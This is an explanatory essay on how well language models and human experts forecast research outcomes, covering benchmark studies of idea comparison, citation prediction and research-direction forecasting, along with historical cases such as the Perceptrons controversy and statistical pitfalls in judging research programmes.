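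Wen and colleagues took both ideas in each pair from the results of a single conference paper, so that both had been tested on the same benchmarks. Each pair needed at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them. A language model wrote descriptions of the ideas, with instructions to leave out any results, and students then checked the test pairs against the papers. In the last of four rounds of checking, they found errors in 2.5% of the labels.

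Wen and colleagues recruited 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics. The researchers had published about 19 papers on average, though one had only two, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Wen and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on 6,000 pairs of older ideas, with the outcomes included. They also had it search earlier papers for relevant evidence. The model was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs.

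| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Fine-tuned model, same pairs | 45 | 64.4% | 50–77% |
| Fine-tuned model, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | 47–78% |
| Fine-tuned model, full test set | 1,585 | 77.0% | 75–79% |

The experts' and the model's intervals for the 45 pairs overlap a good deal. If their mistakes were unrelated, the gap of about 16 percentage points would have a standard error of about 10, so it could easily be due to chance, although Wen and colleagues call it a large margin. The results on the full test set leave little doubt that the model has some skill, even though its interval should be somewhat wider than the table shows because several pairs can come from one paper. The evidence that experts have no skill is weaker. Given their results on these pairs, a panel of five might be right 60% of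 the time, which would be useful to a laboratory choosing what to try first. The 45 pairs were also probably harder than usual, since the model did worse on them than on the rest.

Two other figures from the experiment support the view that these experts knew little about the answers. Wen and colleagues selected the best of the five experts on each topic, using the same pairs to choose and to score them, and those experts were right 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues offer this as a ceiling on human performance, but with about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing independently would be expected to get about 69%. The experts also agreed with their own majority 75.1% of the time, but because each person's vote helps to form the majority, even five people tossing coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time.

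Combining experts' opinions can't help much when each expert is right only about half the time, because the majority will also be right about half the time. By comparison, if five independent experts were each right 60% of the time, their majority would be right 68% of the time.

### Why 50% is not the model's chance level

Language models often prefer whichever option comes first. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues gave the model each pair twice, with the ideas in the opposite order the second time, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the winning idea both times. The score is therefore

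$$\text{score} = c \times a$$

where $c$ is the share of pairs on which the model gives the same answer in both orders, and $a$ is its accuracy on those pairs. A model that always picks the first idea scores zero. One that guesses afresh each time scores 25%, and only a guesser that sticks to its first choice scores 50%.

Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% before fine-tuning and that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, did about as well or slightly better. They concluded that such models were no better than random guessing, but this doesn't follow, because a pair counted as wrong if the model's choice changed with the order of the ideas. If GPT-4.1 chose consistently on 80% of the pairs, for example, it was right on about 65% of those. Some of the rise from 52% to 77% after fine-tuning may therefore have come from the model learning to ignore the order, and only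 the rest from better judgment about research.

The experts saw each pair once, so they would have scored 50% on average by guessing. The scoring rule therefore favoured them in the comparison on the 45 pairs, and a fairer rule could only have widened the gap.

### Leakage and shortcuts

A model can appear to forecast a result that it has already read about, a problem known as leakage. Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in each test pair was published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and they restricted the paper search to earlier work. Each description was still written after the experiments, so its wording might hint at the outcome even with the results removed.

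The team looked for shortcuts of this kind. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas barely affected the model, and it did about as well when the older idea won as when the newer one did. The team then had a language model propose hundreds of other shortcuts, such as preferring specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. The fine-tuned model scored 81% on average when the shortcut favoured the right answer and 69% when it favoured the wrong one. So it relies on such features a little, but they can't account for most of its success.

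The cleanest test used unpublished ideas, which rules out leakage. In an earlier study, researchers had spent an average of 103 hours on each of 35 ideas for better ways of prompting language models, and 33 of the ideas had either clearly beaten or clearly lost to an existing method. The model predicted 21 of these 33 results correctly, which is compatible with guessing even if we set chance at 50%. If the new ideas lost two times in three, always betting on the existing method would have done slightly better than the model.

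### A smaller model and a harder test

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, also predict experimental success. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark. They use the same two-order rule and correctly put chance at 25%. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, on most of the pairs. Its score on the remaining 869 rose from about 20% to 77.1%. GPT-5, a far larger OpenAI model without this training, scored 61.1%.

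Mule and colleagues put no idea in both the training and test sets, but they deliberately gave the two sets ideas from the same years, and often from the same leaderboards. The model could therefore learn which kinds of method won in a given year and apply this to other methods from that year. A real forecaster has no such information, so this was hardly a forecast in the ordinary sense. Many of the papers were also old enough to have been in the original training data of both Qwen3 and GPT-5.

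A second test came closer to forecasting. It used 705 pairs from outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, with results from 2024 onwards. The small model's score fell to 45.7%, level with GPT-5's 46.0%. Both scores are well above 25%, so the models still had some predictive ability, but the small model had lost its large advantage from training. The pairs also differed in that Mule and colleagues had not sorted them by how far apart the two ideas finished. Both models came out in 2025 and may have been trained on some of the papers, so even these scores could overstate how well they forecast.

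Mule and colleagues also tried their models on Wen's test pairs. The best scored 67.5%, which they compare favourably with the 51.4% scored by GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had scored 77% on a slightly smaller version of that set. In its explanations, one version of Mule and colleagues' models began to give an idea's recency as the reason it would win, although the descriptions contained no dates.

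### Predicting citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had been cited more, given their titles and abstracts. As before, an answer counted only if it was correct with the papers in both orders, a requirement that sharply lowers the scores of weak models. Training on pairs drawn from 2.1 million papers raised their most accurate model's score from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, without that training, scored 81.6%. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, far below chance, because it nearly always chose by position.

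Leakage is a smaller worry here than in Mule's main test. Tong and colleagues tested the model on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, all later than its training examples, and it scored 83.1%. The improvement also persisted on papers published after the original models' release and on pairs of papers linked to the same researcher.

The score of 83% is far higher than the AUC of 0.54 that Fang and colleagues found for NIH panels, which is equivalent to ranking a random pair correctly 54% of the time, but the two tasks were very different. Tong and colleagues kept only pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations, which excluded close calls. Their model read the abstracts of finished papers, which usually report what the researchers found, whereas NIH panels read plans. The panels also had to distinguish between proposals that were nearly all good enough to fund.

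Tong and colleagues define impact as the total number of citations a paper can be expected to ever receive, but papers from 2025 have had less than two years to be cited. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel papers are often cited little at first and catch up later, so a model trained on early citations may learn to underrate them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they miss delayed impact. Their model also scored 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions got better reviews. It seems to have learned what researchers tend to like, which funders could already learn by asking researchers.

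Researchers also differ in which proposals they prefer. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of proposals, and tried to predict their choices. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs. Given 15 earlier choices from each person, the system scored 0.693, where 1 is perfect and choices made with more confidence count for more. Most of the score came from a model of general preferences, which scored 0.680 before it had learned anything about the individual. These results don't show whether the preferred proposals would have worked.

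### Predicting what researchers will study next

Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer to forecasting research programmes, because they test predictions about where a field is going. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 tasks about fast-moving areas of AI. A model receives papers published up to a date in late 2025 and must decide, for example, which of several research directions will gain momentum or which obstacle is holding back a line of work. Most of the tasks have a horizon of three or six months.

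Tian and colleagues scored how closely each answer matched later developments, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four language models working without papers scored between 0.59 and 0.63. The team then built each model into three "agents", which search the papers and reason in several steps. The best agent for each model scored only 0.01 to 0.07 higher than the model alone. A score of 0.6 doesn't mean that a model was right 60% of the time, because the scores measure closeness and many tasks accept several answers.

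The agents did get better at citing traceable evidence, and a statistical model of human ratings scored their answers as more persuasive. In one case, an agent's ranking of several lines of research scored 0.89 for evidence but 0.20 for accuracy. It put last the line that the benchmark's answer put first. People who judge research programmes from well-referenced reports risk being misled in the same way, because a report can reach the wrong conclusion even when all its references are relevant.

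To check for leakage, Tian and colleagues searched 5,000 answers from two of the models for names that had appeared only after the cutoff date. They found 117 possible cases and judged that none was actual leakage. The search would miss a model that had learned which direction succeeded and recommended it without using any such name.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents IdeaForecastBench, a benchmark in which models write their own forecasts. A model is given recent papers on one of 52 machine-learning topics and proposes five ideas that researchers will pursue. Another language model then checks whether papers from roughly the next three months match them. The best system, which used the small model Qwen2.5-14B, got at least one match 95% of the time. With the same method, the larger GPT-4.1 did so 76% of the time.

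Li and colleagues investigated this odd result and found that Qwen2.5 wrote vaguer forecasts. They had a language model rate how general each forecast was, without showing it the later papers. Only 21% of the most specific forecasts matched later work, compared with 41% of the most general. A forecast that researchers will "improve the robustness of retrieval" is almost bound to come true. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen2.5's lead came from vagueness and how much from foresight.

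What counts as a match is also unclear. When eight people compared an earlier set of three-month forecasts about research directions with papers to judge whether the forecasts had come true, their agreement was 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues also say they can't rule out leakage, since the models' training data may have included some of the later papers.

### From a result to a programme

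Wen's model had 6,000 finished comparisons to learn from, and Tong's had hundreds of thousands. Each comparison had a clear answer within months or a few years. Research programmes are much rarer, take decades, and often end in ways that people still dispute, as with the vortex atom and knot theory. Rival programmes in the same field also tend to rise and fall together, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred independent experiments.

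A model that picks the better of two ideas has shown discrimination, but it might make the same choice if both were useless. Since most programmes may fail, a funder also needs to know the chance that the better idea will pay off at all, which requires calibrated probabilities. None of the comparisons by Wen, Mule or Tong tests calibration.

Suppose that 10% of programmes succeed and that a model could rank a success above a failure 77% of the time. If its scores followed bell curves, about a third of the programmes in its top tenth would succeed. That would be extremely useful to a funder, but there is no reason to expect the 77% to hold for research programmes. Mule's model lost most of its advantage when the questions moved from language processing to other parts of AI, and moving to programmes is a much bigger change.

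Language models' skill at these forecasts is hard to test because their training data may include the outcomes, a problem known as leakage. A model asked to judge the prospects of string theory as of 1985 has been trained on forty years of arguments about what happened next. Leakage is most likely for the programmes with the clearest outcomes. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1985, but it would have much less to learn from. Otherwise they must wait for the outcomes. A ten-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2036, when the model will probably no longer be in use.

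A forecast can also affect whether a programme succeeds, although it can't change the result of an experiment that someone runs. If a foundation stops funding its mathematicians because a forecaster gave them a 5% chance of success, their theory will probably fail, and the forecast will look accurate. If the foundation instead doubles their budget, more people will join and publish, which will tend to make a forecast of uptake come true.

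Forecasts of single results can still help in judging a programme. The foundation could ask several people for the probability that the group will prove its next planned theorem within a year, average their answers, and check each forecast against the result. Over five years, the foundation would learn whether the group's own confidence predicts its results and which advisers to trust on such questions. It would not learn whether the theorems will matter to anyone else, because the group could prove every theorem on schedule and still, like Carnap's followers, be answering questions that only its own members ask.

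## Famous dismissals and endorsements, and why they give no error rate

Few research programmes have a scored set of forecasts, so people arguing about one often cite history instead. Defenders of an unpopular theory point to continental drift, which most geologists rejected for decades and now accept, while sceptics point to cold fusion. Neither case shows how often confident verdicts on research are wrong.

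### Verdicts and outcomes

Experts can dismiss or endorse a programme, and it can later succeed or fail. The table gives dated examples of each combination.

| | Later succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | Continental drift (1924), atomic energy (1933), mRNA medicine (1995) | N-rays (1904), polywater (1970), cold fusion (1989) |
| Endorsed | Gravitational-wave detectors (1990) | Japan's Fifth Generation computers (1981) |

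Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart. In 1924 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move continents. Jeffreys was right about the forces, but surveys of the ocean floor later showed that new crust forms at underwater ridges and spreads outwards. By about 1970 most geologists accepted that continents move.

*Nature*'s *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) records that Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a scientific meeting's discussion of splitting atoms on 11 September 1933. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), he said experiments had proved that the hope of releasing nature's energy this way was "moonshine". He was discussing beams of protons, and he was right about those, because so few protons hit a nucleus that the beams use far more energy than they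 release. The first nuclear reactor, which a team in Chicago ran nine years later, relied instead on a chain reaction of neutrons. The physicist Leo Szilard said he had the idea for such a reaction after reading a newspaper report of Rutherford's talk.

Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to make medicines from messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. Funders repeatedly turned her down, and in 1995 the university demoted her. One serious obstacle was that synthetic mRNA caused inflammation. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman reported that altering one of its building blocks largely prevented the inflammation, and the main mRNA vaccines against covid used their method. All three dismissed programmes faced real obstacles, and the critics did not foresee how someone would get round them.

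Some dismissals have held up. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and other scientists soon reported seeing its effects. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed the prism that supposedly spread out the rays, but Blondlot's readings did not change. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported polywater, a syrupy new form of water. Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto argued in 1970 that it was ordinary water with impurities, and its leading advocate, Boris Deryagin, eventually agreed. In March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop cell. By November a US Department of Energy panel had found the evidence unpersuasive and advised against a special research programme.

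Japan's government made one of the best-known wrong endorsements. In October 1981 it launched a ten-year, $850 million computer project that emphasised natural language and knowledge-based systems (Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). The American and British governments quickly launched their own computing programmes. The Japanese project produced working parallel computers before it ended in the early 1990s, but it missed its more ambitious goals, and few companies wanted the machines.

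The board of the US National Science Foundation approved LIGO, a pair of detectors for gravitational waves, in 1990. Einstein's theory predicts these ripples in space, but some astronomers thought LIGO would find nothing and take money from better projects. The endorsement proved right when LIGO detected its first wave in 2015, but the verdict depends on when it is made. Kip Thorne, one of LIGO's founders, bet the astronomer Jeremiah Ostriker in 1981 that someone would detect the waves by 2000, and he lost.

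Which cell a verdict belongs in can also depend on how one reads it. Rutherford's remark counts as right rather than wrong if it concerned only proton beams, and Urbach's 1974 verdict on the IQ debate may have been an accurate appraisal although it failed as a forecast.

Hilbert's programme fits none of the cells. In the 1920s David Hilbert wanted to write mathematics as a formal system, with fixed axioms and rules of proof, and prove by elementary means that the system could never produce a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Most logicians take this to rule out Hilbert's original aim. But Hilbert's method of treating proofs as mathematical objects started the field of proof theory. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen used it to prove the consistency of arithmetic, with stronger assumptions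 than Hilbert had wanted to allow. The same year, Alan Turing defined an abstract computer to show that no mechanical procedure could settle every question in logic. Hilbert had hoped there was one.

A sceptic in 1925 would therefore have been right that Hilbert's programme would not achieve its aim, and an enthusiast would have been right that mathematicians would adopt its methods, much as with the vortex atom. But the methods that lasted are harder to call a separate programme here, because they were part of Hilbert's plan from the start.

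### What Minsky and Papert proved

*Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is often cited as a dismissal that set back a field. It was about the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns to classify inputs from examples, which Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the late 1950s. His first machine had 400 sensors, 512 intermediate units that each received signals from up to 40 sensors, and eight output units. Training adjusted only the weights on the connections into the output units. Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights would do a task, his training rule would find such a set in a finite number of steps.

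For some tasks, no such weights exist. An output unit adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total is above a threshold $\theta$. Suppose that it has two inputs and should fire when exactly one of them is on, a task called exclusive-or. It must fire for either input alone, but stay silent for neither and for both:

$$w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad 0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

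The first two conditions make $w_1 + w_2$ greater than $2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2$ is also greater than $\theta$, which contradicts the last condition. An extra "hidden" unit between input and output solves the problem. If both input weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the hidden unit can fire only when both inputs are on, and then subtract 2 from the total.

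Neural network researchers already knew this. Minsky and Papert asked the harder question of how many of the retina's sensors each intermediate unit must be connected to. To tell whether the number of active sensors is odd or even, at least one unit must be connected to every sensor. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, the number of sensors a unit must be connected to grows without limit as the retina gets larger. On a 100 by 100 grid, that number is many hundreds. This defeats the purpose of a perceptron, which is to combine many simple local observations.

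If each unit sees only a small patch, the proof for connected figures is short. Take a long figure in two pieces, designed so that changing either end joins the pieces but changing both ends leaves two pieces again. No unit sees both ends. Let $s$ be the output unit's total for the original figure, minus its threshold, and let the changes at the two ends add $a$ and $b$. The perceptron should fire only for a connected figure, so

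$$s \le 0, \qquad s + a > 0, \qquad s + b > 0$$

Since $s$ is not positive, $b$ must be positive, so $s + a + b$ is positive too. So the perceptron fires when both ends have changed, even though the figure is in two pieces. This is the exclusive-or argument again, with the two ends as the inputs.

Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program solves both problems easily. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't do these tasks at a glance either. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception.

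### What they only conjectured

None of these theorems covers networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert discussed those networks in one short passage. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to them, and they invited others to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile".

This was a reasonable appraisal. In 1962, Rosenblatt had listed the lack of a good training method for such networks among his unsolved problems. Bernard Widrow, who led a neural network group at Stanford, told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Block was also right that the potential of more complex perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored", but he had no training method to offer.

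The judgment was wrong as a forecast. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, a method that starts from a network's error and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it. The language models that Wen and colleagues tested as forecasters are networks with many layers, trained this way.

Papert was not persuaded at first. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), he discussed a multilayer network that took 2,232 rounds of training to learn exclusive-or, and asked whether to be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. He called the story of powerful new network mechanisms "seriously exaggerated" and still thought attempts to use them in practice were misguided. He made this second such forecast after the main technical obstacle had been overcome, when he knew the subject as well as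 almost anyone.

### Money, people and the official history

At least two groups left neural network research before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, so the dates do not fit well with the usual story that funders and researchers left because the book proved neural networks were a dead end. Widrow's group had moved on by the mid-1960s to adaptive filters, where a training rule from its neural network research succeeded and was later used in modems and echo cancellers. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks for robots when its money ran out in 1966.

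Rosenblatt continued his research, but he couldn't get the money for the large machines he wanted. His main backer, the Office of Naval Research, usually made small grants. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could pay far more, but it favoured symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit symbols and rules. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. Congress then added the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget, which limited the Pentagon to funding research of direct military relevance. A colleague at Cornell blamed the amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining grants. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

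The book could still have kept people from returning. Minsky said in 1981 that researchers had published several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout the period, also described its dampening effect. Papert admitted that he and Minsky wrote it partly to stop money and effort going to applications they saw as misleading. But he also wrote that more than half of the book covered what perceptrons could do, and that AI researchers treated it as proof that all neural networks were bad.

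In a later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming an established field with its own funding and authority. Researchers could have read the same theorems as a reason to study more complex networks, and Rosenblatt's group did. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, people rewrote the history of the debate.

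Olazaran is right that the theorems did not justify abandoning multilayer networks. In his thesis, he goes further and treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of the controversy's end, never as a cause. His own interviews make this hard to accept. Widrow left for technical reasons, because he could not train the networks and his filters worked, and he did so before Minsky and Papert had published the book. It is also unclear whether more money would have achieved much. Marshall Yovits, who had overseen Rosenblatt's naval funding, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

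### Why famous errors give no error rate

Counting the table's entries would suggest that half of all dismissals are wrong, but anyone could change that figure by adding cases. If $W$ is the number of wrong dismissals and $R$ the number of right ones, the error rate is

$$\frac{W}{W + R}$$

Historians know of some dismissals that proved wrong, but nobody has counted how many dismissals there were in total. Three wrong dismissals out of ten would be alarming, while three out of ten thousand would be excellent, so the known cases can't give an error rate without that total.

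People also remember errors more readily than correct verdicts. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 ideas and are wrong about 20 of them, or 2%. If histories record half of the wrong dismissals but only one in a hundred of the right ones, they will contain ten wrong dismissals and about ten right ones. A reader will conclude that the experts were wrong half the time.

N-rays, polywater and cold fusion are unusual among correctly dismissed ideas because many scientists took them seriously first. Most dismissed ideas get no such attention. A reviewer turns down a proposal, the applicant tries something else, and historians never learn of it.

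The remembered cases can also make experts look better than they are. If experts dismissed a correct idea and nobody returned to it, it will be missing from the histories or appear there as a failure. The dismissal of mRNA medicine would have looked correct to anyone writing in 2000. So the true error rate could be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest, and adding more of them won't reveal which.

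An unbiased count of mistaken dismissals would start with every dismissal from a given period, such as all the proposals one agency rejected in 1990, and follow each idea for decades. Studies of grant panels and journals come closest to this for single projects and papers, but nobody has done it for research programmes.

### Papers recognised late

Citation records do include the forgotten cases, at least for papers that someone cited. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched about 22 million papers for "sleeping beauties", papers that attract little notice for years and then a burst of citations. Earlier researchers had picked a minimum length of sleep and a minimum number of later citations, and the number of sleeping beauties they found depended on those choices. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a score. If $c_t$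 is the number of citations a paper gets in year $t$ after publication, and $t_m$ is its best year, then

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1,\, c_t)}, \qquad \ell_t = c_0 + \frac{c_{t_m} - c_0}{t_m}\,t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is a straight line from the paper's citation count in its first year to its count in its most-cited year, and the score adds up how far the yearly counts fall below that line. A paper whose yearly count rises by two each year, reaching 20 in year ten, scores zero. One that gets no citations until year ten, when it gets 20, scores 90.

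The scores ran continuously from ordinary papers to extreme ones, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from the rest. Some papers went largely unnoticed for more than 50 years, and a 1901 statistics paper by Karl Pearson for over a century. Chance doesn't explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled citations among physics papers, keeping them in time order, the highest score was 30, whereas one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. The most extreme sleeping beauties often became important outside the discipline they were published in, which a panel of specialists would struggle to foresee.

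This study gives no single figure for how common late recognition is, because there is no natural cut-off. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) sets thresholds and reports that about one in a thousand papers with few or no citations in their first five years became a sleeping beauty. This suggests that neglected papers usually stay neglected, though a looser definition would give a higher figure.

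Neither result is an error rate for dismissals. A paper may have few citations because few people read it, not because anyone dismissed it. Pearson was already an eminent statistician, and his paper could go unused without anyone rejecting it. Ke and colleagues also left out papers that had never been cited, and any dataset of this kind will count a paper as ordinary if it becomes widely cited only after the data are collected. A single paper can also sit unread for a century and still be used later, whereas a research programme needs people who keep working on it.

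### When a dismissal helps to cause the failure

As with the foundation's mathematicians, a programme that loses its money and people is more likely to fail, so its failure does not prove that the dismissal was right. Suppose a funder rejects ten programmes, each with a 30% chance of success if funded and a 5% chance if not. On average, three would have succeeded with funding, but the funder will seem to have been right about 95% of the time. Its record will look better the more the programmes depended on its money.

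The problem is smaller when the critics' evidence doesn't depend on what happens to the programme afterwards. Wood's removal of the prism discredited N-rays whether or not anyone went on funding them. The problem is also smaller when somebody pays for the work anyway. Toyota supported Fleischmann and Pons for years in the 1990s, and researchers funded by Google reported in 2019 that they had searched for cold fusion again and found no evidence of it. Cold fusion got less money than its supporters wanted, but enough to make its dismissal more convincing than that of an idea that got no funding.

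Researchers can measure part of the effect by comparing people just above and just below a funding line, where small differences in score decide who gets the money. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) made this comparison for junior scientists who applied for NIH R01 grants between 1990 and 2005. Those who just won and those who just missed had been similar beforehand on every measure the researchers checked. The winners' grants averaged $1.3 million over five years.

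A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. Among those who stayed, however, near misses published as many papers per person as winners, and their papers were cited more. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited for their field and year, compared with 13.3% for winners. The two differences roughly cancel out. For example, if 80 of every 100 winners and 67 of every 100 near misses stayed, the two groups would produce about the same number of top-5% papers.

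Wang and colleagues suggest that the setback itself improved the work of those who persevered. A simpler explanation is that weaker scientists were more likely to leave after a rejection. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed enough winners with few hit papers to equalize the two groups' dropout rates, and the near misses still came out ahead.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication covering 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America, casts doubt on the suggested benefit of rejection. Among applicants who applied again, near misses had published better-cited papers in the meantime than winners had. But among all applicants near the funding line, whether or not they reapplied, the two groups' later papers were cited at similar rates. The replication team concludes that unfunded scientists probably reapply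 mainly when their work is going well, and that removing weak winners can't fully correct for this. One of the study's peer reviewers added that a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, seemed to account for the effect. Wang and colleagues had found the same advantage when they counted everyone who was still publishing, so the question isn't fully settled, but the evidence that rejection improves research is now weak.

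The replication found firmer evidence for the "Matthew effect", in which early success brings later success. Of the applicants who won early funding, 26% later won more, compared with 15% of those who did not. Near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be chance on its own, so most of the overall gap reflects differences between the applicants. In a statistical model of all the applications, an average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after a win and 29% after a rejection, while reviewers gave previous winners no higher scores. This suggests that rejection reduces later funding mainly by discouraging people from applying again.

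These effects are moderate, but they come from narrowly losing one grant. When a whole field dismisses a programme, its members may lose every funder at once, along with their students and job prospects, and nobody has measured the effects of that.

Both studies also follow people rather than ideas. Widrow would count as a success in either, because he had a distinguished career in telecommunications after he left neural networks, but his departure cost the field one of its strongest groups. Wang and colleagues saw tentative signs that near-miss scientists moved towards fashionable topics. If that is common, an unpopular programme can lose its people even when rejection doesn't harm their careers.

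## What can be inferred from a handful of past programmes

Since nobody knows how often dismissals are wrong, people often forecast by resemblance. They notice that several theories that survived years of neglect shared a trait, find it in a programme they are considering, and conclude that the programme will probably survive too. Such reasoning can be sound, but a handful of cases is rarely enough to support that conclusion.

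Suppose an adviser to the foundation that funds the mathematicians has read the histories of five theories that went unused for years but that people now rely on. In all five cases, outsiders cited the work long before anyone had a use for it, as a few now cite the mathematicians. Call this early outside interest T, and say that a programme has survived if people outside it are using its results thirty years after it began. The adviser's cases and all the figures for T below are imaginary.

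### Five survivors out of five

Finding T in five survivors doesn't show that every survivor has it. If a share $q$ of all survivors has T, then five survivors chosen at random will all have it with probability $q^5$. Setting that probability to 2.5% gives the lower end of the usual 95% interval for $q$:

$$q^5 = 0.025, \qquad q = 0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.48$$

So even if the five are a fair sample, T could be missing from half of all survivors. The adviser would need 36 survivors, all with T, to raise the lower end to 90%.

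Another problem is that the adviser has estimated the share of survivors that have T, but the foundation wants to know what share of programmes with T survive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programmes survive, and all 100 have T, as do 450 of the 900 failures. Then 550 programmes have T, and only 18% of them survive. If all 900 failures had T, only 10% of programmes with T would survive, the same as the overall rate. The adviser can't tell these situations apart by studying only survivors.

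### Counting the failures

Suppose the adviser now looks up eight comparable theories that died out, and finds that outsiders had cited four of them early on.

| | Has T | Lacks T |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | 5 | 0 |
| Failed | 4 | 4 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a table this lopsided, given that nine of the thirteen theories have T and that five survived. There are 1,287 ways to pick five theories out of thirteen, and 126 of them use only theories with T. If T had nothing to do with survival, all five survivors would have it with probability 126/1,287, or 0.098. This one-sided p-value is above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. It is not the probability that T is irrelevant, which also depends on how plausible the link was to begin with.

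In the table, five of the nine theories with T survived, which is 56%. The foundation can't use that figure as a forecast, because the adviser went looking for survivors and so has far more of them than a fair sample would contain. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem by comparing how common the trait is among survivors with how common it is among failures:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(T \mid \text{survived})}{P(T \mid \text{failed})} \approx \frac{(5+1)/(5+2)}{(4+1)/(8+2)} = \frac{0.857}{0.5} \approx 1.7$$

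The extra ones and twos come from add-one smoothing, which adds one imaginary case with T and one without it to each row. Without smoothing, a trait that none of the eight failures had would have an infinite likelihood ratio, and the adviser would have to be certain that any programme with the trait will survive.

We update a forecast by multiplying its odds by the ratio. If 10% of comparable programmes survive, the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.7 gives 0.19, which is a probability of about 16%. The increase is useful to know, but survival is still unlikely. The ratio is also uncertain. If we assume, as add-one smoothing does, that every possible frequency of T was equally likely beforehand, the 95% range for the ratio is about 0.9 to 4.2. The mathematicians' chance could then be anything from 9% to 32%.

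The same table gives stronger evidence about programmes that lack T. All five survivors had T, so the smoothed ratio for lacking it is 0.143/0.5, or about 0.29, which lowers a 10% chance to about 3%. A trait that nearly all survivors have is often more useful for ruling out programmes than for identifying successful ones.

All this assumes that the eight failures are typical, but the adviser could only find failures that somebody had written about. If the failures nobody wrote about had fewer early citations, the true ratio is higher than 1.7.

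### Searching for a trait

The adviser probably didn't start with T. A more natural way to read five histories is to look for anything they share, such as a young founder, hostile reviews or a link with a neighbouring field. Suppose there are twenty such traits, all irrelevant to survival, each present in half of all programmes and independent of the others. Any one of them appears in all five survivors with probability $(1/2)^5$, or 1 in 32. The chance that at least one does is

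$$1 - \left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^{20} \approx 0.47$$

So an adviser who considers twenty useless traits has nearly an even chance of finding one that all five survivors share. If the adviser also counts traits that all five lack, such as early commercial funding, the chance rises to 72%.

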